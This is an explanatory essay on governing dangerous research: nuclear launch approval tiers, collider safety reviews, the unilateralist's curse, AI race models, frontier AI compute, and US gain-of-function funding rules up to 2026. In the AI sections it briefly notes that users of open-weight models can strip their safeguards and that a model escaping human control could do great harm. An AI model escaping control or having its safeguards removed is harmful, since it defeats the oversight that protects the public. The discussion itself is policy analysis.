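President Jimmy Carter issued a successor, usually called PD/NSC-25, on 14 December 1977. Judging by its title in the Federation of American Scientists' list *Presidential Directives (PD)*, it covered experiments with "possible large-scale adverse environmental effects" and the launching of nuclear systems. Carter's title uses "large-scale" to describe the effects, whereas Kennedy's used it to describe the experiments. The later wording suits biology much better, since an experiment on a few cages of ferrets is small but could start a pandemic.

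The part about space launches has had the most visible use. Some spacecraft that travel where solar power is impractical carry plutonium-238, and a generator turns its heat into electricity. An accident could expose people on Earth to radiation. *Overview of the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board Playbook*, by four US officials (Helton, Garman and colleagues), traces joint reviews of such launches to the 1960s and says the 1977 directive wrote down what agencies already did.

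A panel from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NASA evaluated the safety of each launch of a nuclear-powered mission, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?*. The head of the sponsoring agency then asked for the President's approval through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The OSTP director could approve the launch on the President's behalf or refer the decision to the President.

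These reviews generally took four to seven years and cost at least $40 million each, according to an OSTP official cited in *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft* (Ambrose, 2019). The official blamed the lack of guidance on how much risk was acceptable, which left teams to "analyze and analyze until you run out of time". Ambrose writes that the reviews' cost and complexity are partly why the United States has rarely flown nuclear systems and has mostly reserved them for its largest missions.

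So the process probably prevented some launches by making them too expensive to propose. That is a poor way to choose between missions, because a $40 million bill is small for a flagship mission and may be ruinous for a modest one, regardless of which is more dangerous.

In August 2019 President Donald Trump replaced the launch procedure with *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (NSPM-20), which sorts federal launches into three tiers, mainly by the amount of radioactive material, the type of fuel and the dose an accident could give any member of the public. Doses are in rem, and an American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

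| Tier | Launches it covers | Who approves a federal launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times an international reference amount | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | More material than that, a reactor using low-enriched uranium, or at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident that gives someone 5 to 25 rem | Head of the sponsoring agency, after review by an interagency board |
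| III | At least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident that gives someone more than 25 rem, or a reactor using any other nuclear fuel | The President, or the OSTP director for launches outside defense and intelligence |

The memorandum also provides the missing guidance on acceptable risk. The chance of an accident that gives anyone more than 25 rem should not exceed 1 in 100,000. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for doses of 5 to 25 rem and 1 in 100 for smaller doses above 0.025 rem.

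A launch with a 1 in 500,000 chance of giving someone more than 25 rem would meet the first guideline but would still need White House approval. This requirement is good because someone above the sponsoring agency reviews risks well before they reach the limit. It is also very cautious. CSIS compares a dose of 5 to 25 rem to 5 to 25 abdominal CT scans, so a one-in-a-million chance that one person receives a somewhat larger dose is enough to require White House approval.

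Numerical limits work for plutonium because engineers know how much is on board and can estimate the dose from a given release. But the dispute over ferret experiments showed that experts can disagree about the risk of a new virus by a factor of millions. A regulator who copied the three tiers would first have to decide whose estimate to use when assigning an experiment to a tier.

The 2019 procedure also gives the sponsor more control than Kennedy's did. In Tier II, the agency that wants the launch also approves it. A review board with members from up to seven agencies looks for gaps in the sponsor's safety analysis and can recommend more work, but its job does not include repeating the analysis or doing its own. The board reports to the head of the sponsoring agency, who may restrict its membership to protect national security. Under Kennedy's procedure, his adviser could order an independent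 study.

The board's guidance partly compensates for this. It calls for agencies to appoint members from parts of the organisation with no conflict of interest, and it includes procedures for handling dissent. Helton and colleagues also expect the reviewers to stay on after they file their report, which they normally do six to twelve months before launch, in case later changes to the mission affect its safety. But they stress that the guidance is not binding.

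Reviews may now become quicker. In April 2026 the White House (2026) told NASA to develop a reactor that could be ready to launch to the Moon by 2030. It also asked agencies to look for ways to make safety analysis and launch approval more efficient, for example by accepting one another's analyses or using one analysis for several missions. This would save money and avoid pointless repetition, but a mistake in one analysis could affect every mission that relied on it.

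### Could the old rule cover biology or AI?

The 1977 directive's general rule on dangerous experiments seems to have outlasted its launch procedure. In 2019 the White House replaced only the directive's ninth numbered paragraph, so the others were still in force then. It is less certain that they remain in force today. NASA's *Coordinate Nuclear Launch Safety Approval (NLSA) Process* (2006) cites the whole directive, but for launches, so it is not evidence that anyone was still applying the general rule to experiments.

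Kennedy's wording would cover some biology experiments. If a federal laboratory planned a large experiment that might release a dangerous pathogen, it would be hard to deny that the experiment could affect the "biological environment". The rule might not cover a university working on a federal grant, because it applies to experiments that an agency "proposes to undertake". A small laboratory could also argue that its work is not "large-scale", at least under the 1963 version.

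AI is a worse fit because a company that trains a frontier model with its own money is not a federal agency. Most people also would not describe training a model as an experiment on the environment, although a model that escaped human control could do enormous damage to it. A President could write a new memorandum covering federal agencies' AI projects, but that would not be enough to reach private companies. For commercial launches of nuclear systems, the 2019 memorandum relies on the power to license them that Congress had already given the Transportation Secretary. Without a similar power over AI, a President who copied the memorandum could not stop a company by refusing it a license.

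A presidential rule also depends on the President's willingness to follow it. The 2019 memorandum states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so if an agency skipped a step and the White House did not object, an outsider could not sue based on the memorandum alone.

### Brookhaven's collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes heavy atomic nuclei together. Press reports that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth alarmed the public. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to investigate the danger, and they published a report the year before the collider started.

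Kennedy's rule seems to fit this case well. A federal agency was paying for a large experiment, the public alleged catastrophic effects, and the people in charge were confident that the allegations were wrong. Yet in AI Impacts' account, the laboratory handled the review, and neither the President nor his science adviser took part.

The committee considered three possible disasters. The first was a black hole, which it judged very unlikely on theoretical grounds, though it did not estimate the probability. The second was a vacuum transition, in which a collision would change empty space into a different state that would spread outwards. The committee spent most of its effort on the third, strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Its members thought theory alone was enough to "exclude any safety problem at RHIC confidently".

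The committee also made an argument that did not depend on theories about strangelets. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the Moon throughout its history. If such collisions readily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist. The committee used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the collider would cause a disaster. The limit ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on the assumptions.

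With 6 billion people alive at the time, the highest limit corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths, which almost anyone would refuse to risk, and the lowest to about a tenth of a death, which many people would accept. Both are upper limits, but the Moon's survival could not show that the collider was safe enough unless people also accepted the more favourable assumptions, so the committee's confidence really rested on its theory.

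Other physicists, Dar and colleagues, argued that if nature often produced dangerous strangelets, stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. They put the limit on the risk at 1 in 50 million and called it "safe and stringent". That claim led Kent to multiply the limit by the world's population. CERN published their report while building a larger collider of its own, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

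Evidence from distant stars has an advantage over some other arguments from survival, because a faraway star could explode without killing the people watching it. For the vacuum transition, the committee gave a limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶, citing earlier work that relied on the many cosmic-ray collisions in our past, none of which had destroyed us. AI Impacts is sceptical of that argument. If one of those collisions had destroyed our part of the universe, nobody would be here to count it, so people would see no such disaster in their past however dangerous the collisions were.

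The committee also backed away from the most important question, which was how much risk was acceptable. An early version of its report described the limits as "a comfortable margin of error". In the final version, the physicists said they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. This was honest, because expertise in physics doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk other people should face. But someone had to decide, and no independent body had that job when the laboratory went ahead with a report on how likely a disaster was.

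Refusal was also unlikely because by 1999 most of the money had been spent and the collider was nearly ready to run. AI Impacts concludes that the physicists assessed the risk only because of unexpected press attention. Reviewing the risk before construction would have cost no more and would have made refusal far cheaper.

### CERN and the courts

CERN had more warning than Brookhaven. It reviewed the safety of its Large Hadron Collider in 2003, five years before the machine first ran, and again in 2008, using the argument from cosmic rays both times. Like Brookhaven, it commissioned the reviews itself. The European governments that pay for CERN could have withheld the money, but they were also the project's sponsors, and no outside body could veto it.

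Opponents therefore sued in the United States and Europe, but failed to stop the collider. Ambrose recounts that protesters had also failed in an American court to stop the launch of NASA's Cassini spacecraft, which left for Saturn in 1997 carrying 33 kilograms of plutonium.

Lawsuits to stop a collider are hard to win because a judge usually asks whether harm is likely and compares it with the cost of an order to stop. The collider's opponents can show only that a disaster is conceivable, while the laboratory can show exactly how much a delay would cost. If the judge multiplies the tiny probability of disaster by the loss of everyone on Earth, the answer depends almost entirely on a probability the judge cannot check. Most of the physicists who could check it work in the same field as the defendants, and many of them are looking forward to the results. A judge could still ask whether the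 safety review was independent and whether it addressed the best objections, which requires much less knowledge of physics.

An American court could at most have told the US government to withdraw its support for CERN's collider. The collider would still have been there, because it lies under the border between France and Switzerland and CERN is an organisation of states. A court also has to wait until somebody sues, so it can't help with a danger that outsiders have not noticed.

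These cases show that a refusal could have worked, but not that a reviewer would have refused, since the bomb test and both colliders went ahead. The Manhattan Project's leaders, the US government and CERN's member states each controlled the site and budget of their project and had years to change their minds. If CERN's members had refused to pay for the Large Hadron Collider, its physicists could not have run the experiment elsewhere, because no other laboratory had a machine capable of it.

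## Why dispersed AI and biotechnology research has no single gatekeeper

A virologist whose university refuses an experiment can try another university, funder or country, whereas CERN's physicists had nowhere else to run theirs. When many groups can do the same work, one refusal does little to prevent it, and a single group that goes ahead may be enough to cause the harm.

### The unilateralist's curse

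Suppose that five laboratories could each carry out an experiment that would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of misjudging it and going ahead, and they decide independently. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. If each of *N* groups wrongly goes ahead with probability *q*, the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

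With 20 groups, the chance rises to 88%. Five groups could bring their combined chance back down to 10% only if each cut its own error rate to about 2%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a harmful project can go ahead even if nobody is selfish or reckless. In their model, every group wants to proceed only if the project would benefit the world, and its estimate of the benefit is as likely to be too low as too high. The average of many such estimates tends to be close to the truth. But the most optimistic group decides for everyone, and its estimate tends to be too high, by an amount that grows with the number of groups. In one of their examples, the project's harm is as large as the typical error in a group's estimate. Each group then has about a 16% chance of thinking the project beneficial, and with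 only four groups the chance that someone goes ahead is about 50%.

The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is a clear historical case. Many people could have brought them there in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly because he thought that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The formula assumes that the groups' mistakes are independent. Scientists read the same papers and often train in the same places, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If all five laboratories always reached the same judgement, the chance of a bad experiment would stay at 10%, and if they shared only some of their errors, it would be between 10% and 41%. But laboratories that share errors are also less likely to warn each other about them. Real groups also have selfish reasons to go ahead, which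 make *q* larger.

A gatekeeper could help even if it were no wiser than the laboratories. If one body with the same 10% error rate decided for all five, the chance of a bad experiment would fall from 41% to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule, under which the tallest person able to act decides for the whole group. The rule would remove the bias towards action as long as everyone obeyed it.

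Other remedies are more practical. Groups can share their data and reasoning before they decide, although they may still disagree, and sharing the data is sometimes dangerous in itself. A group that cannot consult the others can demand a larger expected benefit before it acts, just as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than her own estimate of the item's value because winning suggests that she has overestimated it. Groups can also agree to follow a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, try to predict the result and follow that.

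It is less clear who should have a vote. If only those able to do the work can vote, the vote excludes scientists who never learned the technique because they thought it too dangerous, and everyone else who would bear the risk. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems without settling them. They also point out that obeying national law may only move the curse from scientists to countries, because the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to allow it. If every country had a veto, one overly pessimistic government could block a good project for the whole world.

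Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse does much harm overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' own admission that much of what we now call progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They add that the curse may have corrected an excess of caution in earlier societies, which strongly discouraged independent thought, whereas modern science gives prizes for originality. They support neither reply with measurements. A better answer, at least for existential risks, is that people survived earlier mavericks' mistakes and so could learn from them.

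### Racing

The curse comes from honest mistakes, but competitors can also take risks knowingly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

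How much safety a team gives up depends partly on how much it minds losing, which the model calls enmity, *e*. At 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another number, *μ*, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and each responds as well as it can to the others, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is

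1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls by half, the chance falls to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Making four rivals half as hostile therefore does as much good as merging them into two.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two fully hostile teams, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% (again with *μ* at 1), because a leader with a close rival has more reason to cut corners. This complicates the advice to share data, since news about who is ahead could make the race worse. Groups should still tell one another about dangers they discover.

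More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win.

These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always slow a team down, and they leave out the customers a company might lose by selling an unsafe product. But the model explains how a team that wants everyone to be careful can still cut corners because it can't rely on its rivals to do the same. A gatekeeper could help by holding all teams to the same standard.

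### How many laboratories are there?

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 3,515 biosafety level 3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. Most probably never make a virus more dangerous, unlike the few that work on airborne bird flu. But many of the others already have the containment such work requires, and could start it if they had the staff and the money.

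A single world gatekeeper would first have to find the laboratories, and nobody is sure how many operate at biosafety level 4, the highest level. Garbuglia and colleagues cite one count of 110, another of 69 and a World Health Organization figure of 43. The counts differ partly because of definitions, since the count of 69 includes laboratories still under construction. But there is also no complete international register, and RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) points out that countries have no duty to report these laboratories internationally. According to King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023), the total operating, under construction or planned rose from 59 to 69 in two years.

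National rules differ a great deal. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (GAO, 2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, compared American guidance with that of ten other members of the G20 group of large economies. Australia, Canada and China had equivalents for most of the extra American precautions for high-risk agents and research, but other members' documents matched much less closely. The comparison covered only written guidance, not enforcement. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, 91.6% of countries with at least one level 3 laboratory have no guidelines for dual-use research of concern, whose results can be used for harm as well as good. The WHO publishes advice on laboratory safety, but according to *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, no global body enforces it.

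Even within one country, the rules can depend on who funds the research. GAO describes an American policy on enhanced pandemic pathogens that applies to federally funded research. Institutions that take National Institutes of Health money for research on engineered genetic material must follow the agency's guidelines for that work. The government does regulate work on a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, with legal penalties for violations. But a privately funded project on an organism that isn't on the list can fall outside all of these rules.

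### The horsepox experiment

In January 2018, David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta in Canada published a paper describing how they had made a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work as a possible step towards a new smallpox vaccine, according to *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018).

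Inglesby (2018) argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the main danger of making horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, was the published information, which could make smallpox easier to recreate. Only two laboratories in the world may officially keep live smallpox virus, and they need a WHO committee's permission to study it. Those rules did not require permission to make horsepox.

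The university's biosafety officers approved the project. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) add that they told the WHO about their research interests, obtained a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. Inglesby writes that they never asked for the WHO committee's approval, although Evans was a member, and that the committee heard about the work only after they had finished it. Both accounts can be true, because they could have told the WHO about their interests without asking permission for the experiment. The virus already existed by the time there was a paper for the agencies to evaluate.

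University biosafety officers mainly check whether a virus could escape and infect staff or neighbours, and horsepox posed little such danger to people. It is unclear whether anyone with the power to refuse approval asked if a possible vaccine was worth making smallpox easier to recreate. Evans himself said that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of some steps in the work. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, note that US policy on dual-use research would not necessarily have covered the project either, because horsepox is not a regulated pathogen.

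There may also have been a safer way to get the virus, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later said it would have shared its horsepox strain. Noyce and Evans say that synthesis also gave them "commercial freedom to operate", which roughly means that a company could develop the virus without infringing other people's legal rights. That benefited the company, but any increase in the risk of smallpox fell on everyone.

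Noyce and Evans reply that talented scientists did not need their paper as a guide and that the work still takes advanced training. DiEuliis and Gronvall agree that the paper is not a recipe for smallpox, and add that the United States has enough vaccine for most of its population. They may be right, and a careful gatekeeper might have approved the experiment. But the experiment would probably have gone ahead even if they had been wrong.

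Critics wrote to the publisher asking it not to publish the paper, but the publisher consulted an internal committee and published it anyway. Inglesby observes that several journals might reject such a paper, but only one has to accept it. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

### Falling costs and small steps

As costs fall, more groups are able to do research in which a mistake could be dangerous. Noyce and Evans report that the cost of gene synthesis fell about 250-fold in ten years, and Inglesby cites a news report that put the cost of the horsepox project at $100,000. A technique that only a national laboratory can afford today may be within a university's budget in ten years, so refusing a project may only delay it. A delay can still be useful if it gives others time to develop a vaccine or other defence.

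Gatekeepers also have trouble when danger builds up over many papers. Researchers made a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and a bacterium's much larger genome in 2010. According to DiEuliis and Gronvall, nobody doubted after 2010 that scientists could make any virus this way. It is hard to say which of these projects a gatekeeper should have refused. The early ones were far from smallpox, and by 2018 the horsepox team could argue that others had already revealed most of what mattered.

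Fifty papers that each cut the cost of a dangerous technique by 5% would together cut it by 92%, though a reviewer might reasonably see nothing alarming in any one of them. A gatekeeper could address this by limiting a whole line of research instead of judging each experiment by what it adds. It would then have to refuse some projects that are nearly harmless on their own, and the researchers would understandably feel penalized for other people's work.

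AI developers also advance in steps, and each new model may be only a little more capable than the last. But leading models are expensive to train, so a gatekeeper has fewer and larger decisions to make.

### Few companies can train a frontier model

In some ways, frontier AI is more like a particle collider than virology. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city, and only a handful of companies can afford it. A government can easily find buildings that large and learn who owns them, though it can't see from outside what a company is training. It could also restrict the supply of chips, since very few firms make the most advanced ones.

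So frontier AI lacks a gatekeeper mainly because of politics and competition. The United States or China could require a licence for each large training run, but neither could enforce that requirement on companies in the other country. Their rivalry keeps what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity high, even when there are few teams. An agreement between the two countries would still cover most companies at the frontier, but no two countries could do the same for laboratories spread across 149 countries.

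This advantage may not last long for any particular capability, because some companies release open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run or alter the model on their own computers. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model and reported that it performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming.

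Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. Running or altering a model takes far less computing power than training it, so users with modest equipment can remove its safeguards. AI may then be even more dispersed than virology, since copying a file is much easier than building a laboratory. An AI gatekeeper therefore has to act before a company trains a dangerous model, or at the latest before it releases the weights. If the gatekeeper stops only the most advanced company, it may gain just the few months that others need to catch up.

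### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers how much control the world would need if a technology were both ruinous and easy to make. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the secret. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but students forced out of the field would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that real nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to produce.

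Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways, or a mix of good and bad), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology cannot be un-invented. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no international authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

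Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The world could therefore be vulnerable in his sense without facing an existential risk.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom concludes that general protection would require much stronger policing and global governance. Some discovery might let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with materials that anyone can get. He thinks general preparedness for that would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some scenarios before anyone made the discovery. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

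*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technological development may not have to continue. If one person in 100 million wanted to destroy civilisation, there would be 83 such people, and most would probably lack the skill to do anything difficult. But they would be much more dangerous if the technology were as easy to use as Szilard's imaginary bomb. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to such scenarios, and warns against relying too much on governance.

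Worldwide surveillance would also take away everyone's privacy to catch very few people. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, it would bring suspicion on 830,000 innocent people. Its operators could use it against journalists, political opponents and anyone else who tried to remove them from power. A world government that nobody could remove might itself be an existential catastrophe, since a permanent tyranny could ruin humanity's future without killing anyone. If a single world authority wrongly banned a line of medical research, no country could continue the research and show that the ban was a mistake.

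Bostrom replies that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He is probably right, but they would first want strong evidence of the danger. Like Szilard, a government might be unable to publish that evidence without making the danger worse, and citizens would have good reason to distrust a government that asked for such powers but kept its evidence secret.

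Bostrom also suggests narrower measures that would give partial protection, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These would probably not stop a determined state or an unforeseen danger. But they would be much easier to repeal if they turned out to be mistaken, and far less useful to a would-be tyrant.

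## Conditions on public money for dangerous biology

A government that funds research can refuse to fund a dangerous experiment without having to license every laboratory in the country. This gives a few US agencies great influence over virology, the most important being the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Since 2011 the US government has repeatedly rewritten its rules for gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

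### The bird-flu experiments and the first pauses

In late 2011 the public learned that Fouchier's group and another, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had each made a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. NIH had helped pay for both projects. Its reviewers had judged the science, but no federal rule required anyone to ask in advance whether the virus would be too dangerous to make. The government's biosecurity advisers examined the work only once the papers were ready for publication. They asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed their minds, and both papers appeared in 2012.

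In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to pause this work for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government announced new policies for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens the month after the pause ended. The pause gave officials time to act, but the researchers could have ended it whenever they liked.

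In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily, and NIH later exempted some projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began requiring NIH to send the riskiest proposals to a department panel for extra review before funding them.

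That panel seems to have reviewed only three or four projects in its first five years. Perhaps very few researchers proposed anything dangerous enough, but the government's biosecurity advisers warned in NSABB's *Rapport original du National Science Advisory Board for Biodefence des Etats Unis* (2023) that officials could overlook research on pathogens with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic. They considered the extra review itself "generally appropriate", but wanted investigators and universities to do more to identify such work. The weakness was therefore mostly in identifying dangerous projects and sending them to the panel.

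### The 2024 policy and the order to replace it

In May 2024 the White House's science office, OSTP, issued a policy that required special review of more experiments than before, though it was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). People who usually disagree about this research mostly liked it. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who clashed with Fouchier over accident risks, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance and gave it an A minus. He disliked how little the public would learn about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

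COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and types of experiment that need review. In a joint letter with two professional societies, COGR added that NIH still hadn't explained what documents it wanted, although the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

In Executive Order 14292, signed on 5 May 2025, President Trump told officials to replace the policy and, in the meantime, to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. In a statement reposted by OncoDaily, NIH said staff at its infectious-disease institute had listed the projects that might qualify for suspension, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH suspended dozens of projects, according to press reports that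 summer.

Memoli's concern was reasonable, since the institute was clearing projects it had chosen to fund. But its staff knew the projects best, and the full list probably included work that any expert would have called harmless.

The order set deadlines of a few months for new restrictions. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virology. The government published the policy on 28 July 2026, nearly fifteen months after the order.

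### What the 2026 policy bans

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research at home and abroad. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

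Research counts as DGOF if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules);
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or making a vaccine against it less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
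4. making it more stable or better at spreading;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

To fall under the ban, research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Without this condition, the ban would cover a huge amount of ordinary biology, because the policy's definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that harms a person, animal or plant, or that spoils food. A student who breeds a mould to resist a farm fungicide would achieve the third outcome, but probably could not do much damage to society.

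A second category, potential DGOF research, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. Agencies can fund it after a special review. Under the policy, "potential" means a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

Much therefore depends on the difference between a "non-trivial" likelihood and a "substantial" risk, but the policy gives no number for either. If experts estimate a 5% chance that an experiment will make a virus spread more easily, one official could call that substantial and refuse the money, while another could call it only non-trivial and send the project for review. The rules for launching plutonium into space avoid this problem by setting numerical limits.

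### How a project gets approved

The procedure for a new proposal is as follows.

1. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge, decides whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it may be either, the investigator and a committee at the university or company make an initial comparison of its risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
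3. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.
4. The funding agency checks the investigator's answer. If it is considering a potential DGOF project, it requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.
5. A single review body for the whole US government studies these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
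6. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan.

If it later appears that the work may be DGOF research, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. This matters because researchers can make a virus more dangerous by accident, as happened with mousepox.

The review body is the most important improvement on the 2017 framework, which covered only the health department. An agency that favours risky research can no longer rely on its own reviewers. The body's members must include experts in biosafety, medicine, ethics and law enforcement, among other fields. The body must publish their names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. This partly addresses Lipsitch's 2024 complaint about secrecy.

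But the body only makes recommendations, and the policy does not specify what happens if the agency disagrees. The funding agencies also create the body, and government officials can sit on it. Under Kennedy's 1963 rule, by contrast, the President made the final decision on the most worrying experiments.

Research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security can get a faster review, which takes 30 days or less. An agency can ask for this only if the research's potential benefits exceed its potential risks. This condition is odd because the agency must already have weighed the risks and benefits to know that the research qualifies.

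### The judgment inside the ban

The ferret experiments would clearly meet the first condition, since their purpose was to make bird flu spread between mammals. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against this research, reads the policy as prohibiting both these experiments and any recreation of the 1918 pandemic flu virus (Wain-Hobson 2026). Officials today would probably agree with him, but the policy's text does not quite guarantee it.

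A footnote to the definition says that some research will help develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm to society. An official who believed that the ferret work helped with vaccines and accepted Fouchier's tiny estimate of the accident risk could conclude that the consequences did not outweigh the benefits, so the ban would not apply. Someone who accepted Lipsitch's much higher estimate would reach the opposite conclusion.

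A funder has to weigh risks and benefits somewhere, so the definition can reasonably include a judgment. But the policy presents the result of that judgment as a prohibition and gives very little guidance on how to reach it. It doesn't specify how probable a disaster must be, how many deaths would be too many, or how much weight to give a possible vaccine.

The policy's examples of serious consequences suggest a low threshold. They include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs a health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. Both are bad, but far less so than human extinction. A project that could cause a trade dispute over wheat might face the same ban as one that could start a pandemic. If officials apply the policy broadly, it could stop a great deal of research that poses no existential risk.

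### Can anyone check the investigator's answer?

The investigator is the first to judge whether an experiment is dangerous, and is both the person who knows most about it and the one with the most to lose by saying yes. Wain-Hobson approves of this arrangement because government officials are always catching up with the science. He quotes Bhattacharya's comparison with Enrico Fermi, who calculated the chance that the first nuclear chain reaction would blow up Chicago before he started it there in December 1942. The comparison is less reassuring than Bhattacharya intends, because Fermi was checking his own experiment and the people of Chicago depended on him to get it right.

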